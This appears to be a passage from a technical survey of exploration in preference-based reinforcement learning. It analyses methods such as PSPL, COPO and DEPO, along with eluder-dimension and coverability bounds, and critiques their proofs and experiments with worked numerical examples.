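A learner often already has a batch of comparisons collected by someone else and can add a limited number of new ones. Agnihotri and colleagues (AISTATS 2026) study this situation. Their method, Posterior Sampling for Preference Learning (PSPL), is designed to produce a good final policy, without regard to losses during learning.

PSPL starts with a probability distribution over possible rewards and transitions and updates it with the offline comparisons. Then, much like DPS, it randomly draws two models in each round and compares their best policies. At the end, it returns the best policy for the most probable model.

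PSPL adds a model of the judge's competence. One parameter measures how consistently the judge picks the trajectory with the higher score, and another measures how close the judge's idea of the reward is to the true reward. The learner can then give less weight to offline answers from a poor judge.

After K online rounds, the bound on the final policy's expected loss is of order √(S²AH³/K) for a fixed offline dataset. The bound also shrinks exponentially with the number of offline comparisons, which is hard to believe because it depends on the size of the offline dataset and the judge's error rate, but not on which states the dataset covers. For example, in an environment with a million states, 4 actions and 5 steps, with a judge who errs at most 10% of the time, 300 offline comparisons bring the bound below 0.001 after a single online round, although the offline trajectories can have visited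 at most 3,000 states. The formula for the error rate also has a problem, probably a wrong sign, since it makes judges more accurate the less they know about the reward.

The experiments are more informative than the theorem. They use a practical version of PSPL that replaces exact sampling with bootstrapping, which refits the model on random subsets of the comparisons and treats each fit as a sample. PSPL had lower regret than DPS and Dueling RL in RiverSwim and in MountainCar, a task in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. Its regret fell further with more offline data or a more competent judge. PSPL and DPS both started with 1,000 offline comparisons from a very competent judge, while Dueling RL had none, so the comparison with DPS is fairer.

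If no online answers are possible, PSPL returns the best policy for its most probable model given the offline data, and the theorem gives no guarantee for K = 0. The quality of that policy then depends on whether the batch contains the right trajectories. A developer who can still choose the batch could fill it with pairs generated using REGIME or the random rewards of Schlaginhaufen and colleagues.

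## Visit counts as a bonus when the feedback is a comparison

Finding the most informative pair of policies is hard even in small environments. It takes less computation to encourage exploration by counting how often the learner has tried each option and adding a bonus that shrinks as the count grows. Count-based Online Preference Optimization (COPO), by Bai and colleagues, applies this idea to language models trained on comparisons. It replaces the elliptical bonus with one based on counts. The two bonuses are equal when the learner observes rewards, but they can differ widely when it observes comparisons.

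### From widths to counts

Suppose every option has its own feature, and the learner observes a reward each time it tries one. The matrix V is then diagonal, and the entry for option y is N(y) + λ, where N(y) is the number of visits. The elliptical width of that option is therefore

1/√(N(y) + λ).

With a small λ, the bonus is about 0.5 after 4 visits and 0.1 after 100. A count-based bonus is therefore the elliptical bonus for options that share no features. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes the same link in the other direction, with confidence sets in feature space replacing visit counts in linear problems.

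Exact counts are little use if options rarely repeat. A language model almost never writes the same long response twice, so nearly every response would have a count of 0 or 1. A pseudo-count estimates how often the learner has seen something similar. In *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Lobel, Bagaria and Konidaris (2023) trace the idea to a 2016 method based on a density model, which assigns a probability to every state. If one more visit to a state changes the model a lot, the state was probably rare. But the density model has to produce normalised probabilities, raise a state's probability after every visit, and update exactly once per visit. The last requirement rules out ordinary training in batches.

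Hashing is simpler. *CDE* (2025) condenses the language model's last-layer states for a response into one vector, multiplies it by a fixed random matrix and keeps only the signs of the results. Sixteen signs, for example, would define 65,536 buckets. The bonus is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of responses in the same bucket so far. Similar responses tend to share a bucket, though unrelated ones sometimes do too. Bai and colleagues rejected hashing partly because of these collisions and partly because they thought it would require training an autoencoder, but the random matrix in *CDE* needs no training. *CDE* works with rewards that a program can check, so the learner observes the reward of each response and counting responses is appropriate.

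### COPO's optimistic objective

COPO's theory assumes a linear reward. Let φ̄(π) be the average feature vector of the responses that policy π gives, over all prompts. In each round, the learner picks the policy with the highest

θ̂ᵀφ̄(π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + ξ‖φ̄(π)‖_{V⁻¹}.

The first two terms are the usual objective with estimated rewards, and the third is the elliptical bonus for the policy as a whole. If the true weights lie in the confidence set, the loss in a single round is at most 2ξ‖φ̄(π_t)‖_{V⁻¹}, where π_t is the chosen policy. As in Saha and Gopalan's proof, this bound is 2ξ times a width.

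The theorem that sums regret over the rounds gives a bound of order d√T/γ, but its proof has the gap described earlier. Part of the gap is harmless. With four possible responses, each with its own feature, λ = 4 and 1,000 rounds, the proof limits the sum of squared widths to 44.2, but the actual sum is at least 62.5. The four probabilities always add up to one, so φ̄(π) always has the same component along (1, 1, 1, 1), and differences between responses never add data in that direction. This component therefore contributes 1/16 per round, or 62.5 in total. It corresponds to the absolute level of reward, so a repaired proof could leave it out.

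A more practical problem is that both responses in a comparison come from the current policy in the proof, but the bonus favours policies that concentrate on one response. With two responses, no data and λ = 1, the width is 1 for a policy that always gives the same response and 0.71 for one that gives each half the time. If β is small, the policy will probably produce the same response twice, and comparing a response with itself gives no information. The fixed reference response suggested earlier would avoid this too.

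### An average of widths is not the width of an average

To turn the bonus into a count, Bai and colleagues use a lemma for the case where every prompt-response pair has its own feature:

‖φ̄(π)‖_{V⁻¹} = E[1/√(N(x, y) + λ)].

The left side is the width of an average feature vector, and the right side is an average of widths. Suppose a policy gives four responses equally often and N + λ = 100 for each. The left side is then √(4 · (1/4)²/100) = 0.05, and the right side is 0.1. With k equally likely prompt-response pairs and equal counts, the right side is √k times the left. For the 60,000 prompts in COPO's experiments, that factor is about 245, even if the policy gives only one response to each prompt.

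This error is fairly harmless. If V is diagonal, the right side is never smaller than the left, so the learner stays optimistic and explores more. A tuned coefficient can also absorb a constant factor. In practice, the average also lets the learner calculate a bonus for each response separately.

### Who was compared with whom

The lemma also assumes that V is diagonal. Bai and colleagues adapted it from earlier work on offline reinforcement learning, where each observation concerns a single state and action. A comparison between y and y′ instead adds to V the outer product of the difference between their feature vectors. Each diagonal entry of V still counts how often a response appeared, but the off-diagonal entries show which responses it was compared with. V is λI plus the graph Laplacian described earlier, and the count-based bonus leaves out the links between responses.

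Suppose the judge has compared a with b 100 times and c with d 100 times, but has never compared a or b with c or d. With λ = 1, every response has a count-based bonus of 1/√101, or about 0.1. The width of the difference between a and b is also about 0.1. But the width for a and c is 1.0, and more comparisons within the two pairs would never bring it below 1. The table shows what happens if the judge then compares b with c.

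| Comparisons of b with c | Count-based bonus of a | Count-based bonus of b | Width of the difference between a and c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.099 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.095 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.071 | 0.14 |

Ten comparisons across the gap remove two thirds of the uncertainty about a and c, while the count-based bonuses hardly change.

If we treat every comparison as a wire with an electrical resistance of one unit, and λ is close to zero, the squared width of a pair is the resistance between its two responses. A hundred parallel wires between a and b have a resistance of 0.01, which gives a width of 0.1. Without a wire between the two groups, the resistance from a to c is infinite, and only λ keeps the width finite.

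A learner that relies on counts can get stuck on a suboptimal choice. Suppose the true rewards are 0 for a, −2 for b, 3 for c and 2 for d. The comparisons show that a beats b by 2 and c beats d by 1, but not how the rewards in one pair relate to those in the other. Regularised regression centres each pair on zero and estimates the rewards as 1, −1, 0.5 and −0.5. With a bonus coefficient of 1, the optimistic values are 1.1 for a and 0.6 for c, so the learner chooses a. If it keeps comparing a with b, the optimistic value of a never falls below 1, and the learner loses 3 in every round relative to choosing c. A bonus defined on pairs gives c an optimistic advantage over a of −0.5 + 1.0 = 0.5, so the learner would compare the two.

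Counts work for some patterns of comparison. If every response is compared with the same reference response, we can set the reference's reward to zero and drop it from V, which leaves a diagonal matrix. If each response is compared equally often with all the others, with m comparisons per response, the width for any pair is close to √(2/m), or 1.41 times the count-based bonus.

In language-model training, only responses to the same prompt need to be comparable, and a few comparisons can link them all. But the problem can return when the learner generalises across prompts. For example, a model might answer half of the prompts formally and half informally, always using the same style for both responses to a prompt. Both styles then have high counts, but the judge never compares one with the other, so the learner cannot tell which style the judge prefers.

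### Counting with coin flips

COPO estimates its counts with the coin-flipping network of Lobel and colleagues. Each time the learner visits a state, it flips a fair coin and records +1 or −1. Let z be the average of the results c₁, …, c_m after m visits. Then

z² = (1/m²) Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢcⱼ.

The m terms with i = j all equal 1. Every other term averages zero, because the flips are independent and each is as likely to be +1 as −1. The expected value of z² is therefore m/m² = 1/m. With three visits, for example, the flips all agree a quarter of the time, which gives z² = 1. Otherwise z² = 1/9, so the average is 1/4 + 3/4 · 1/9 = 1/3.

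A single z² is a noisy estimate, so the learner flips several coins at each visit and averages the squares. Bai and colleagues use 20 coins. With that many, the variance formula of Lobel and colleagues implies that the estimate of 1/m is typically off by about 31% when m = 100, so the bonus, which is the square root of the estimate, is off by about 16%. For a state visited once, z² is always 1, so the estimate has no error. Lobel and colleagues prove that coins give the least noisy estimate of any distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

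The network removes the need for a list of states. Each training example pairs a state with the vector of coin flips from one visit. If a state occurs m times with different flips, no network can predict them all, and the prediction with the smallest squared error is their average. The mean square of the network's outputs therefore estimates 1/m, and the square root of that estimate is the bonus.

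A linear network shows how the estimate extends to similar states. After fitting, its output for an input s is sᵀ(Σ sᵢsᵢᵀ)⁻¹ Σ sᵢcᵢ, where the sums run over all visits. The cross terms again average zero, so the expected square of each output is

sᵀ(Σ sᵢsᵢᵀ)⁻¹s,

which is the squared elliptical width of s with λ = 0. If every state has its own feature, this equals 1/N. The network is therefore a way to approximate the elliptical bonus without inverting a matrix. In COPO, each input describes a single response, so the network estimates the width of single responses. Training it on the feature differences of compared pairs would bring it closer to what the theory of comparisons requires.

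For a state unlike anything in the training data, the network's output tends to be close to zero, so the most novel states would receive the smallest bonus. Lobel and colleagues correct this by adding the output of a second network with fixed random weights, scaled so that a new state starts with a pseudo-count of about 1. Bai and colleagues do not mention this second network in their description of COPO. If they left it out, the bonus could discourage novel responses.

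In a 42 × 42 grid that the agent saw only as images, Lobel and colleagues' bonus closely matched the true value of 1/√N after 100,000 steps. A density model gave the same bonus to states visited once and states visited 25 times. Their method's advantage over random network distillation grew as they made the environment more random. Text generation has no such randomness, so those gains may not carry over to language models. Repeated visits can still average out the errors of an inconsistent judge.

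### How COPO trains a language model

Bai and colleagues used UltraFeedback, a set of about 60,000 prompts with two existing responses each, and split it into three parts, one per round. Each round has four steps:

1. The current model writes one response to each prompt.
2. PairRM, a ranking model with 0.4 billion parameters, ranks this response and the two existing ones. The best and the worst become a training pair.
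3. The coin-flipping network trains on the new responses. Its input is the last hidden state of a fixed language model.
4. The language model maximises −L_DPO + α · E[1/√(N(x, y) + λ)], where L_DPO is the DPO loss, the average is over the model's own responses, and α sets the strength of the bonus.

The bonus in step 4 reaches less far than the optimistic objective in the theory, which searches over all policies. Gradient training adjusts the log-odds of each response in proportion to

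π(y|x) · [bonus(y) − average bonus].

A response with a probability of 1 in 10,000 therefore gets a push 1,000 times weaker than an equally novel one with a probability of 1 in 10. Bai and colleagues' formula for the push also contains the factor exp(r̂/β), where r̂ is the reward implied by the model's own probabilities. By the definition of r̂, this factor equals π/π_ref, and it only corrects for sampling from the reference model instead of the current one, although Bai and colleagues cite it as the reason the push favours high rewards as well as low counts.

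The data collection also leaves little room for exploration. The model samples at temperature zero, so it always picks the most likely token at each step. Each prompt appears in only one round, so the network's counts can only influence responses to other prompts. If the new response ranks second of the three, it adds to the counts, but DPO never trains on it.

### Results on Zephyr and Llama

Bai and colleagues compared COPO with online DPO and with SELM, which adds an optimism term to DPO without using counts (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024, *Self-Exploring Language Models*). The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 in percent. The starting models had length-corrected win rates of 15.41% (Zephyr-7B after one round of DPO) and 22.92% (Llama-3-8B-Instruct).

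| Model and method | Length-corrected, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Uncorrected, round 3 | Average length, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, online DPO | 20.53 | 22.12 | 22.19 | 19.88 | 1,717 |
| Zephyr, SELM | 20.52 | 21.84 | 24.25 | 21.05 | 1,694 |
| Zephyr, COPO | 26.43 | 27.21 | 26.91 | 23.60 | 1,739 |
| Llama, online DPO | 30.89 | 33.91 | 33.17 | 32.18 | 1,930 |
| Llama, SELM | 31.09 | 33.53 | 34.67 | 34.78 | 1,948 |
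| Llama, COPO | 33.68 | 34.30 | 35.54 | 32.94 | 1,930 |

COPO has the highest length-corrected win rate on both models. On Llama, its lead over SELM is less than a point, and SELM has the higher uncorrected win rate. In the last round on Zephyr, COPO's responses became longer (1,739, up from 1,655) and its length-corrected win rate fell slightly. Bai and colleagues suggest that the bonus may encourage longer responses because they can look novel. On Llama, however, COPO's responses became slightly shorter from round to round.

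Most of COPO's lead on Zephyr appears in round 1, before exploration could have produced it. In that round, all three methods train on responses from the same starting model, labeled by the same ranking model. The bonus can change what the model learns from these data, but it can't affect which data the model collects until round 2. After round 1, COPO gained 0.5 points on Zephyr and 1.9 on Llama, while online DPO gained 1.7 and 2.3, and SELM gained 3.7 and 3.6.

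Differences in training may explain part of the early lead. COPO used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, while the baselines trained the whole model. The baseline figures exactly match those of Zhang, Yu and colleagues, so Bai and colleagues probably copied them. On Llama, COPO with a very weak bonus (α = 0.01) already reached 32.89% in round 1, two points above online DPO. By round 3, it reached 33.76%, compared with 35.54% at the chosen strength of 0.1 and 34.82% at 0.5. These runs all used the same method, and they suggest that raising the bonus from 0.01 to 0.1 added about 1.8 points. Bai and colleagues did not report a run of their setup without a bonus.

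The best evidence that exploration helps comes from a test on Llama with a fifth of the data. COPO gained 3.5 points between the first and last rounds (from 28.32% to 31.80%), while online DPO and SELM gained about 1.5 each. This fits the idea that a bonus matters most when the existing data cover little.

Using a better reward model made a larger difference than adding the bonus. With an 8-billion-parameter reward model in place of PairRM, COPO reached 41.78% on Llama and SELM reached 39.21%.

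### A bonus defined on pairs

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, define the bonus on pairs of responses instead. Their method, DEPO, gives each pair the elliptical bonus for comparisons,

b(x, y, y′) = ξ‖ψ‖_{V⁻¹},

where ψ = φ(x, y) − φ(x, y′). In the example with four responses, it is ten times as large for a and c as for a and b.

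To get the features, DEPO averages a fixed model's last-layer states over the tokens of a response and reduces the result to 512 numbers with a random projection. It then subtracts the average over the responses to the same prompt. V is a 512 × 512 matrix, and DEPO uses a standard formula to update its inverse after each comparison instead of recomputing it.

DEPO adds the bonus to the estimated reward gap before converting the gap into a probability. It maximises the DPO objective plus α times

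E[σ(β · m(y, y′) + b(x, y, y′))],

where m(y, y′) is the log-ratio log(π/π_ref) of y minus that of y′. Here, y comes from the policy in training and y′ from a separate sampling policy. By the DPO formula, β · m is the reward gap implied by the policy, so the expression is an optimistic estimate of how often y beats y′.

The theorem bounds preference regret, which measures how much less often the learner's response beats the sampling policy's response than the optimal policy's response would. For a finite set R of candidate rewards, this regret is of order

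√T · log(|R|/δ) + d√T/γ,

leaving out other logarithms. Zhang, Tang and colleagues also give a bound for diverse tasks, in which every direction of feature space gets an average squared difference of at least g in every round. It replaces the second term with √d · (√(T/g) + 1/g²)/γ, and they present it as an improvement.

The assumptions behind the bound for diverse tasks nearly rule out an improvement. ψ has length at most 1, so its squared components add up to at most 1. The diversity condition requires at least g in each of the d directions, so g is at most 1/d, and √(dT/g) is at least d√T. The bound can therefore be better only by a logarithmic factor. With 512 features, even that requires more than 134 million rounds, because until then the 1/g² term is larger. The diversity condition is also hard for a successful learner to satisfy, because the two responses in a pair become more alike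 as its policy settles on good responses.

Another weakness of the proof is that it treats the rewards implied by the trained policy as if they were the logistic-regression estimate, which is what the confidence bound covers. DEPO trains the policy on the bonus as well as on the comparisons, so its implied rewards generally differ from that estimate. A larger α always gives a smaller bound in the proof, but in the experiments, doubling α from its default lowered the win rate on one test from 92.8% to 89.6%.

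### DEPO in practice

The version of DEPO used in the experiments avoids sampling new responses for the bonus. For each stored comparison, it uses

σ(β log[π(y′|x)/π_ref(y′|x)] + b),

where y′ is the response from the sampling policy. This term raises the probability of a response the model has already given, even if the judge rejected it. It contains no incentive to produce an uncertain response that is not yet in the data.

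The bonus b also has little effect in this formula. It does not depend on the policy being trained, so it only changes the weight of each stored comparison, through the slope of σ. Zhang, Tang and colleagues scale the bonus so that a typical pair has b = 0.02, which changes the slope by at most about 2%. At the start of training, when π = π_ref, the change is about 0.01%. When the first term is positive, a larger b reduces the slope, so more uncertain pairs get less weight.

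In the main comparison, every method trained a Llama-3-8B model for three rounds. The baselines were online DPO, XPO (Xie and colleagues' method) and POPO, whose bonus has the same form as DEPO's but without b.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0, % | LiveCodeBench easy, % | Medium, % | Hard, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | 36.14 | 57.6 | 14.5 | 8.7 |
| XPO | 38.23 | 58.4 | 15.2 | 9.4 |
| POPO | 40.13 | 58.2 | 15.0 | 9.2 |
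| DEPO | 41.56 | 62.5 | 18.8 | 9.7 |

For the test on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, Zhang, Tang and colleagues used each method to train a different model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct. The program that passed more test cases won the comparison. DEPO gained about four points over POPO on the easy and medium problems. On AlpacaEval, it gained 1.4 points, with reported uncertainties of 0.6 to 0.7 on each figure. These gains are surprisingly large for a change of about 2% in the weight of a typical comparison. The researchers report no uncertainties for the programming results. They also did not test DEPO against COPO, so the experiments do not show whether a bonus on pairs works better than one on counts.

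They also measured whether DEPO collected more varied comparisons. They report that the ten strongest directions in feature space account for 59% of the total variation for DEPO and 69% for online DPO. They also report an effective number of directions, defined as the squared sum of the covariance matrix's eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares, which is 81% of all directions for DEPO and 73% for online DPO. These figures are inconsistent, because if ten directions account for 59% of the variation, the effective number is at most 29, or 6% of the 512 directions.

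## Beyond linear rewards: what the proofs must assume

Most of the bounds so far assume that the reward is linear in features the learner knows in advance. This excludes neural networks that learn their own features. For richer classes of reward functions, theorists need another way to bound how long exploration can take.

### Realizability, completeness and the eluder dimension

Realizability means that the true reward function is in the class of candidates the learner searches. Some methods also search a class of value functions, which predict the total future reward from each state and action. For these methods, the optimal value function must also be in the class of value functions.

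Completeness concerns the calculation that links one step to the next. For a candidate value function f and a candidate reward r, the backup of f is

(𝒯f)(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[max over a′ of f(s′, a′)],

which is the reward now plus the best value that f predicts for the next state s′. A class is complete if it contains the backup of each of its members. If the learner never observes the rewards of single steps, this has to hold for every candidate r, not only the true one. Enlarging a class can only help realizability, but it can destroy completeness, because each new function has a backup that the class must also contain.

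Neither assumption limits how often the learner can be surprised. For linear rewards, the elliptical potential lemma does that. The eluder dimension extends the idea to other classes. An input x is α-independent of earlier inputs x₁, …, x_n if two functions f and g in the class satisfy

√(Σ (f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ))²) ≤ α and f(x) − g(x) ≥ α.

An input x is α-independent of earlier inputs if two functions in the class nearly agree on those inputs but differ by more than α at x. The learner can therefore gain information by trying x. The eluder dimension at accuracy α is the length of the longest sequence in which every input is α′-independent of those before it, for some fixed α′ ≥ α.

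For linear functions of d features, the eluder dimension is of order d·log(1/α), because each surprise needs a roughly new direction. At the other extreme, suppose there are a million responses and, for each one, a candidate reward equal to 1 for that response and 0 for all others, plus a candidate that is always 0. However many worthless responses the learner has tried, it can't tell which of the rest, if any, has reward 1, so the eluder dimension is one million.

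A single ReLU neuron, which computes max(0, θᵀx − b), can behave in the same way. If θ and x have length 1 and b is close to 1, the output is zero unless x points in almost the same direction as θ, and the number of clearly different directions grows exponentially with d. *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* (2021) proves that the eluder dimension of this class is at least (R/(4α))^(d/2), where R sets the scale of the functions. With R = 40α, this lower bound is 100,000 for d = 10 and 10 billion for d = 20.

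### Confidence sets over preference functions

*Human-in-the-loop* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) introduced Preference-based Optimistic Planning (PbOP), the first method for general function classes. PbOP assumes no hidden reward and instead learns a preference function f(τ₁, τ₂), which gives the probability that τ₁ beats τ₂, and a model of the transitions. Both must lie in known classes with a low eluder dimension. Some policy π⋆ must also win at least half of its comparisons against every other policy. Regret measures by how much π⋆'s win rate against the learner's policies exceeds one half.

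Each round has four steps:

1. Fit a preference function f̂ to past judgements by least squares. Keep every function in the class whose squared differences from f̂, summed over the pairs compared so far, stay below a threshold.
2. Give each pair of trajectories a bonus equal to the largest disagreement about it between any two remaining functions. For a linear class, this is essentially the elliptical bonus.
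3. Do the same for the transitions. Ordinary methods test a transition model by how well it predicts the value of the next state, but here the learner has no values to predict. PbOP instead uses whichever function of the next state, with outputs between 0 and 1, the remaining models disagree about most.
4. Keep as candidates the policies whose estimated win rate plus bonuses is at least 1/2 against every rival. Run the two candidates with the largest expected bonuses and have the judge compare them.

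For example, a policy with an estimated win rate of 42% against some rival stays a candidate if the bonuses add up to 0.10, but not if they add up to 0.05. The algorithm chooses the pair as in Dueling RL, but with general bonuses instead of elliptical ones, and the proof works the same way.

Over T rounds, the regret is at most of order

√(d_P·H·T·log N_P) + √(d_f·T·log N_f),

where d_P and d_f are the eluder dimensions of the transition and preference classes. N_P and N_f are their covering numbers, the number of functions needed to approximate everything in the class. The number of states does not appear. If both classes are linear, the bound becomes d_P√(HT) + d_f√T, where d_P and d_f now count features. With 10 features each and 5 steps, the average loss falls to 0.1 after about 105,000 rounds, leaving out constants and logarithms.

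Chen, Zhong and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order (d_P + d_f)√T. They show that a preference learner could solve a problem that gives only a pass or a fail for each attempt, by preferring passes to fails and breaking ties with a coin flip. The upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of √H in the first term, which the researchers conjecture a better analysis would remove.

This near-match applies to win probabilities that are themselves linear in the features. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the upper bound on d_f is multiplied by the square of the ratio between the logistic function's largest and smallest slopes. That factor is about 1.6 if rewards differ by at most 1, but about 30 million if they can differ by 10. Using a general function class therefore does not remove the dependence on the curvature constant.

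PbOP is also impractical to run. The judge may care about the whole trajectory, so the learner has to consider policies that depend on the full history. With two actions, two next states and five steps, there are 341 possible histories and so 2³⁴¹ deterministic policies, more than 10¹⁰². Only 512 of them depend on the current state alone. Like Dueling RL, PbOP has to check every policy against every other, and each check involves bonuses that require their own search. Chen, Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the method is computationally inefficient.

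The preference-to-reward interface P2R uses an ordinary algorithm for planning but still needs a reward class with a low eluder dimension. *OPRIDE* (2026), a method for learning from existing trajectories, makes the same kind of assumption about differences in total reward.

### Using coverability instead

In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) study feedback that arrives only at the end of a trajectory. Their bound depends on coverability, a property of the environment, instead of the eluder dimension. Coverability is the smallest number C for which there is a distribution over state-action pairs at each step such that no policy visits any pair with more than C times the probability the distribution assigns to it.

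Suppose an agent sees camera images that always reveal which of 20 underlying states it is in, but no two images are identical. The number of possible images is unlimited, but with 4 actions the coverability is at most 80, because a distribution that picks the underlying state and the action uniformly achieves this bound.

The learner chooses a value function and a reward function together to maximise the predicted value at the start, minus penalties for contradicting the feedback and for violating the Bellman equation. For each h from 1 to H, it then follows the resulting policy for h steps and a fixed reference policy for the remaining steps. In the preference version, the judge compares each of these trajectories with one from the reference policy, and logistic regression replaces least squares. The learner also subtracts the reference policy's estimated value from its objective, because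 comparisons depend only on differences in reward.

If realizability and completeness hold and total rewards lie between 0 and 1, the learner finds an ε-optimal policy with about C·d·H³/ε² comparisons, where C is the coverability and d is the number of parameters in the function classes. In the camera example, with d = 10, H = 5 and ε = 0.1, this is 10 million comparisons. The theorem for preferences omits another constant, which the appendix gives as 4e^(2B)/B² when total rewards in the Bradley–Terry formula span a range of B. This constant is about 30 for B = 1 and 19 million for B = 10.

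Fitting the reward first and planning afterwards can fail. Chen, Jia and colleagues give an example with two steps, where only the second action matters. The true reward is 0.20 for the first step, then 0.20 for action A or 0.19 for action B. A false candidate assigns 0 to the first step, then 0.38 to A or 0.39 to B. Both give a total of 0.39 if the agent picks B. A learner that settles on the false candidate keeps picking B, never sees evidence against it, and loses 0.01 in every round. The joint search avoids this because the highest possible total is 0.40 under the true candidate and only 0.39 under the false one.

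If the transitions are deterministic, the learner needs neither completeness nor a separate reward class. The reward of a step then equals the value of the chosen action minus the best value at the next state, so a value function determines the total reward of every trajectory. The bound for this simpler method grows as H⁴ instead of H³, and the proof covers observed total rewards, not comparisons.

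### When end-only feedback is exponentially more costly

A reward that is easy to learn step by step can be very hard to learn from totals. Chen, Jia and colleagues prove this with a two-step task. The agent first picks a unit vector a from a large set, and this choice becomes the next state. An unknown vector v from the same set determines the rewards:

- first step: [max(0, aᵀv − b) + aᵀv + 1] / 3
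- second step: [1 − aᵀv] / 3

A learner that observes both rewards can work out v from the second one, which is linear in v, in about d²/ε² attempts for d-dimensional vectors. In the total, the linear parts cancel and leave [2 + max(0, aᵀv − b)]/3. With b = 0.6, one can choose the set so that every vector except v gives a total of 0.67, while v gives 0.80. A learner that observes only the total then has to try the vectors one by one, and such a set can hold about 70,000 vectors in 100 dimensions and about 5 billion in 200.

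Comparisons do not help, because any two trajectories that avoid v are equally likely to win. The rewards at individual steps each have a low eluder dimension, but the sum of these rewards is the single neuron described earlier. This is consistent with the coverability bound, since the coverability here is at least the number of vectors.

More frequent feedback would make this task easy. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (2026) studies intermediate cases, where the learner receives a noisy total reward or a yes-or-no outcome for each segment of a trajectory.

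### From trajectory coverage to state-action coverage

Even with a well-behaved reward, learning from total rewards seems to require data on every sequence of actions a good policy might take. In a task with 20 steps, and one state and two actions per step, random play takes each action half the time. Any policy therefore takes an action at most twice as often as random play does, so state-action coverage is 2. But random play produces a particular sequence of 20 actions only once in about a million attempts, so trajectory coverage is 2²⁰.

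Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that the smaller number is enough, at a price that is polynomial in H. Let e(τ) be the error in a trajectory's estimated total reward, which must be a sum of errors at single steps. Their change-of-measure lemma bounds the mean squared error under a new policy π by

E_π[e(τ)²] ≤ H³ · C_sa · E_data[e(τ)²],

up to constants and logarithms, where C_sa is the state-action coverage. In the example, the factor is 16,000 instead of about a million.

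The difficulty is that errors at different steps could cancel in the data but not under π. The proof uses the fact that what happens after a state does not depend on how the agent reached it. If the errors before a state varied a lot, the later errors could not consistently cancel them, and the totals would vary too. Small errors in the totals therefore imply that the partial sums of the errors are nearly constant at each frequently visited state. The remaining states are rare in the data, and π can visit them at most C_sa times as often.

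This argument needs data from a single policy whose actions depend only on the current state, so a policy cover that picks one of its policies at the start of each episode does not qualify. Suppose one policy always goes left and the other always right in a two-step task. State-action coverage is 2, but comparing the two trajectories cannot determine the value of going left and then right. Switching policies partway through an episode produces the missing combinations.

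Jia and colleagues extend the result to preferences, including DPO with deterministic transitions. But the result has no benefit for a language model whose actions are single tokens, because the state contains the whole text so far. The last state and action therefore identify the complete response, and the two kinds of coverage are the same.

In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) work out how many trajectories are needed to learn from a fixed dataset. With step rewards between 0 and 1 and good coverage, learning from total rewards takes on the order of H⁴/ε² trajectories, a factor of H more than the known lower bound for step-by-step rewards. Their result for preferences has the same leading dependence on H, apart from constants that depend on the range of total rewards.

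They also show that it matters whether rewards add up across steps. If a trajectory of H steps succeeds only when every step is right, a learner may need at least 2^(H−2) trajectories to get within 1/8 of the best policy, even with a state-action coverage of 2. For 20 steps, that is 262,144 trajectories.

### Kernel classes

Kernel methods lie between linear functions and general classes. A kernel measures how similar two state-action pairs are and corresponds to an infinite list of features whose importance declines at a known rate. *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao, 2026) assumes that the reward and the transitions are both linear in these features. Its method, PROSTO, estimates the reward by logistic regression and adds random noise to the estimate, much as Wu and Sun do. PROSTO uses an elliptical bonus for the transitions.

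For the Matérn family of kernels, the regret over T rounds grows as

T^(1 − (q − 1)²/(2q(q + 1))), with q = 1 + 2ν/d,

where ν measures smoothness and d is the combined dimension of states and actions. The average loss always shrinks eventually, but it can do so very slowly. With ν = 2.5 and three dimensions, halving it takes about 130 times as many rounds, compared with 4 times for regret of order √T. With ten dimensions, it takes a billion times as many.

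The running time is polynomial in the number of rounds, T, but the exponent grows with the dimension. For three dimensions and ν of at least 1, the running time is of order T¹⁸, or 10³⁶ operations for 100 rounds. Pavlovic and colleagues ran PROSTO on simulated three-dimensional problems, where the average regret fell over time, so they presumably used a faster approximation. They leave open whether the regret bound can be made optimal. The methods with the best rates for observed rewards divide the space into small regions, which does not work when feedback covers a whole trajectory.

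### Judges who do not fit the model

All these proofs also assume that the judge's answers follow the preference model. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) relax this in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*. In each of T rounds, M judges compare the same two trajectories. Each judge's win probabilities may differ from the ideal ones by a total of at most ω over all rounds. Their method has regret of order √(T/M) + ω, and no method can improve on this dependence on T, M and ω.

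Suppose four judges are all off by one percentage point in each of 10,000 rounds. Then √(T/M) is 50 and ω is 100. A learner that ignores this bias can lose on the order of ω√T, which here is as bad as losing in every round. When the bias is constant, ω grows with T, so even the best learner may never get its average loss below about 0.01, however many judges with the same bias are added.

A judge may also be unable to choose, for instance between a faster trajectory and a safer one. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) allows "incomparable" as an answer and proves that with two or more objectives, no model that meets its basic requirements has a convex loss. Standard software may then stop at a poor estimate, which cannot happen with ordinary logistic regression.

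### The multi-step methods compared

The table shows what each method assumes in return for its guarantee.

| Method | Reward class | Transitions | Preference model | What the proof bounds | Can it be run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEPS | Any | Few states | Win rate rises with the gap in policy value | Steps and comparisons | Yes, in simplified form |
| DPS | One weight per state-action pair | Few states | Linear in the reward gap | Regret, asymptotically | Yes |
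| Dueling RL | Linear in trajectory features | Few states | Bradley–Terry | Regret | Not as stated |
| PbOP | No reward; preference class of low eluder dimension | Class of low eluder dimension | General, with one unbeaten policy | Regret in win rates | No |
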